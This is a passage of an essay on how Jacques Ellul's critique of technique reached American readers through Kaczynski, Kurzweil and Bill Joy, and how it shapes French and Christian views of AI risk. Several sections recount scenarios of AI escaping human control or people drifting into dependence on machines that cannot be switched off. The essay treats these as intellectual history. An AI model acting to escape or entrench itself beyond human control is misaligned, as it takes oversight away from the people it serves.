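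Ellul's admirers could reply that a biblical prophet, unlike a forecaster, warns people so that they will change. Ellul wrote a book about Jonah, who announced that Nineveh would fall in forty days, but the city repented and survived. This reply doesn't distinguish Ellul from Yudkowsky and Soares, who also say that disaster will come unless people change course and plainly hope to be wrong.

Distrust of AI companies probably matters more. When the head of a company says that its product might end the world, a listener may reasonably wonder whether he is advertising its power. This suspicion is also common in France outside the tradition. In a study for Ifri, a French institute for international relations, Pajot (2024) identifies one strategy in the AI debate as drawing regulators' attention towards long-term risks. But some people who warn of AI takeover have no product to sell. Azaïs concedes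 this when he calls Geoffrey Hinton sincere. Hinton, an AI pioneer, left Google in 2023.

A reader of Bernanos or Charbonneau will also ask who is responsible. The physicist insists that AI is a choice, not a law of nature like gravity, and a story about rebellious machines can seem to excuse the people who made that choice. Semaines sociales de France, which placed its 2025 conference under Ellul's patronage, quoted the pope's advice to ask whether an innovation favours justice and strengthens solidarity. These are good questions about a hospital's new software, and a citizen can also ask them about a superhuman AI, but only if she first takes seriously the possibility that somebody will build one.

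### How Ellul reached America

In March 1962, about two dozen experts spent a week in Santa Barbara, California, discussing the nature of technology at the invitation of the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Ellul contributed a paper. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* reports that the papers came out later that year and that the Cuban missile crisis made their subject look urgent. Huxley had recommended Ellul's book at Robert Hutchins's research centre in the town, and John Wilkinson, who worked there, translated it as *The Technological Society*.

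The 1964 translation found more readers than the original had. Vandenbroeck explains that technique was already more advanced in America, so Ellul's claims seemed relevant there sooner. France was in the middle of thirty years of fast growth, and a gloomy provincial professor was easy to ignore. Ellul never visited America. According to BibliObs, French readers gradually rediscovered him later, among them Greens, the writers of *Limite* and the farmer and activist José Bové.

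### Kaczynski's passage on dependence

Kaczynski, a former mathematician living in a cabin in Montana, read Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* in the early 1970s. He later said he was delighted to find someone saying what he had already been thinking. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) reports that he and Ellul corresponded.

The political theorist Sean Fleming has traced the main ideas of Kaczynski's manifesto to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski took from Ellul the idea that technique is autonomous and that nobody can reform it piece by piece. He did not take his remedy from Ellul, a Christian anarchist who rejected violence. According to UnHerd's account of Fleming's study, Kaczynski inspired several groups, including a terrorist group in Mexico.

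In 1995 Kaczynski sent the 35,000-word manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and threatened to kill more people unless they printed it. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that the FBI advised publication in the hope that someone would recognize the writer. His family recognized him, and the police arrested him.

In one passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and he considers two cases. In the first, machines make their own decisions. He says that people would not choose to hand over power and that machines would not wilfully seize it. People would let machines decide more and more because the results were better. Eventually the decisions needed to run society would be too complex for anyone to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

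In Kaczynski's second case, a small elite keeps control, and the mass of people become superfluous because nobody needs their work. A ruthless elite might kill them, while a kindly one would look after them, give them hobbies and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. He thought they might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

Neither case is a takeover scenario in the usual sense, because the machines have no aims. The first is close to Ellul's view, since people lose control through many sensible decisions that nobody coordinates. It also anticipates the idea of gradual disempowerment by thirty years. The kindly version of the second resembles Bernanos's paradise of the robots, though nothing suggests that Kaczynski had read him. The danger from a ruthless elite owes less to Ellul, who thought technique constrained the powerful too.

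### Bill Joy turns the page

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across this passage by accident. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his optimistic next book, which quoted the passage and named Kaczynski only on the following page.

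Joy had particular reason to be appalled, because one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter. He called the crimes murderous but "saw some merit in the reasoning", and began showing friends the passage before telling them who had written it. He added the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that competing robot industries would push the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, an answer Bernanos would have found more frightening than Moravec's prediction.

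According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), some people seized on the Kaczynski quotation, although Joy's main worry was destructive self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a microscopic robot might copy itself. Small groups might make such things with knowledge alone, without the rare materials a nuclear weapon requires. Joy concluded that people should give up some lines of research.

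Ellul's ideas therefore reached Joy at third hand, through Kaczynski and Kurzweil, and Joy does not mention Ellul when explaining how he became alarmed. The idea that reached him was that people could drift into dependence until they had no practical way out. Joy's prediction of catastrophe should not be attributed to Ellul's work, because his fear of extinction came mostly from Moravec's account of competing robots and from his own experience with computer networks, where he had seen how quickly copying could get out of control.

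### Readers who don't fit

Other North American readers of Ellul have reached the supposedly French conclusion that the harm is already present. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023), from Memorial University in Canada, considers the fear that AI will escape control, as described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, and argues from Ellul that machines are already out of control. *More than Machines?* (2023), an article in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal, turns to Ellul to ask whether AI is really a threat to humanity or only a complicated tool that looks frightening.

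Vandenbroeck, who writes in French, takes the opposite view of the open letter that Azaïs attacks. She quotes the letter, including its question about nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us. She calls it a striking challenge, and says that Ellul and Tillich could have predicted that nobody would act on it. She and Azaïs nonetheless both take from Ellul the idea that people should profane technique, which for her means making room for prayer, slowness and friendship.

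Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who lives in Ireland and has many American readers, is even harder to classify. In a 2012 essay he wrote that he had been reading Kaczynski and worried it might change his life. He later joined the Orthodox Church, and his book *Against the Machine* (2025) draws on Ellul among others. Most of his criticism concerns what technology has already done to places, bodies and faith.

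But he also fears superintelligence, for a religious reason that few engineers would give. In his 2023 essay "The Universal", he suggested that the people who think they are building a mind may be making a body for a spiritual power that already exists. No experiment could test this, but it shows that a Christian can reject the idea that a machine is only a tool, and so find takeover easier to believe in than a secular critic does. Ellul offers some precedent. He described money as a spiritual power that acts on people in his theology, though he kept that language out of his sociology.

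### Nationality, books or friends?

Some French organizations do warn of losing control of AI. In September 2025, the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA in Paris helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. It mentions mass unemployment and manipulation as well as AI that could far surpass human abilities. The appeal is a few paragraphs long and cites no philosopher. Anti-Tech Resistance also warns of extinction. The group draws on Kaczynski, through whom some of Ellul's thought has returned to France from the United States.

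These cases suggest that reading Ellul is neither necessary nor sufficient for focusing on present harms, though it may make that focus more likely. The tradition probably gives people who already distrust technology companies a better vocabulary and some respected thinkers to cite. Lavignotte notes that Ellul is a reference for writers who oppose economic growth, such as Serge Latouche and Alain Gras. Someone who comes to Ellul through them has usually decided what the main problem is before reading him.

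Whether readers worry about present harms or future catastrophe could depend as much on the people they talk to as on the books. Joy worked among engineers who discussed robots and nanotechnology over dinner, so he read the passage on dependence as a forecast. The French physicist teaches teenagers and sees every week what chatbots do to their essays.

Evidence about causes would have to come from people whose views changed. Letters or interviews might identify a reader who stopped taking AI takeover seriously after reading Ellul, or one who started to. A survey could compare French people who have read these authors with people of the same age, education and politics who have not. Researchers could also fairly cheaply give some students a chapter of Ellul and others a chapter of Simondon, then ask both groups the same questions about AI a month later.
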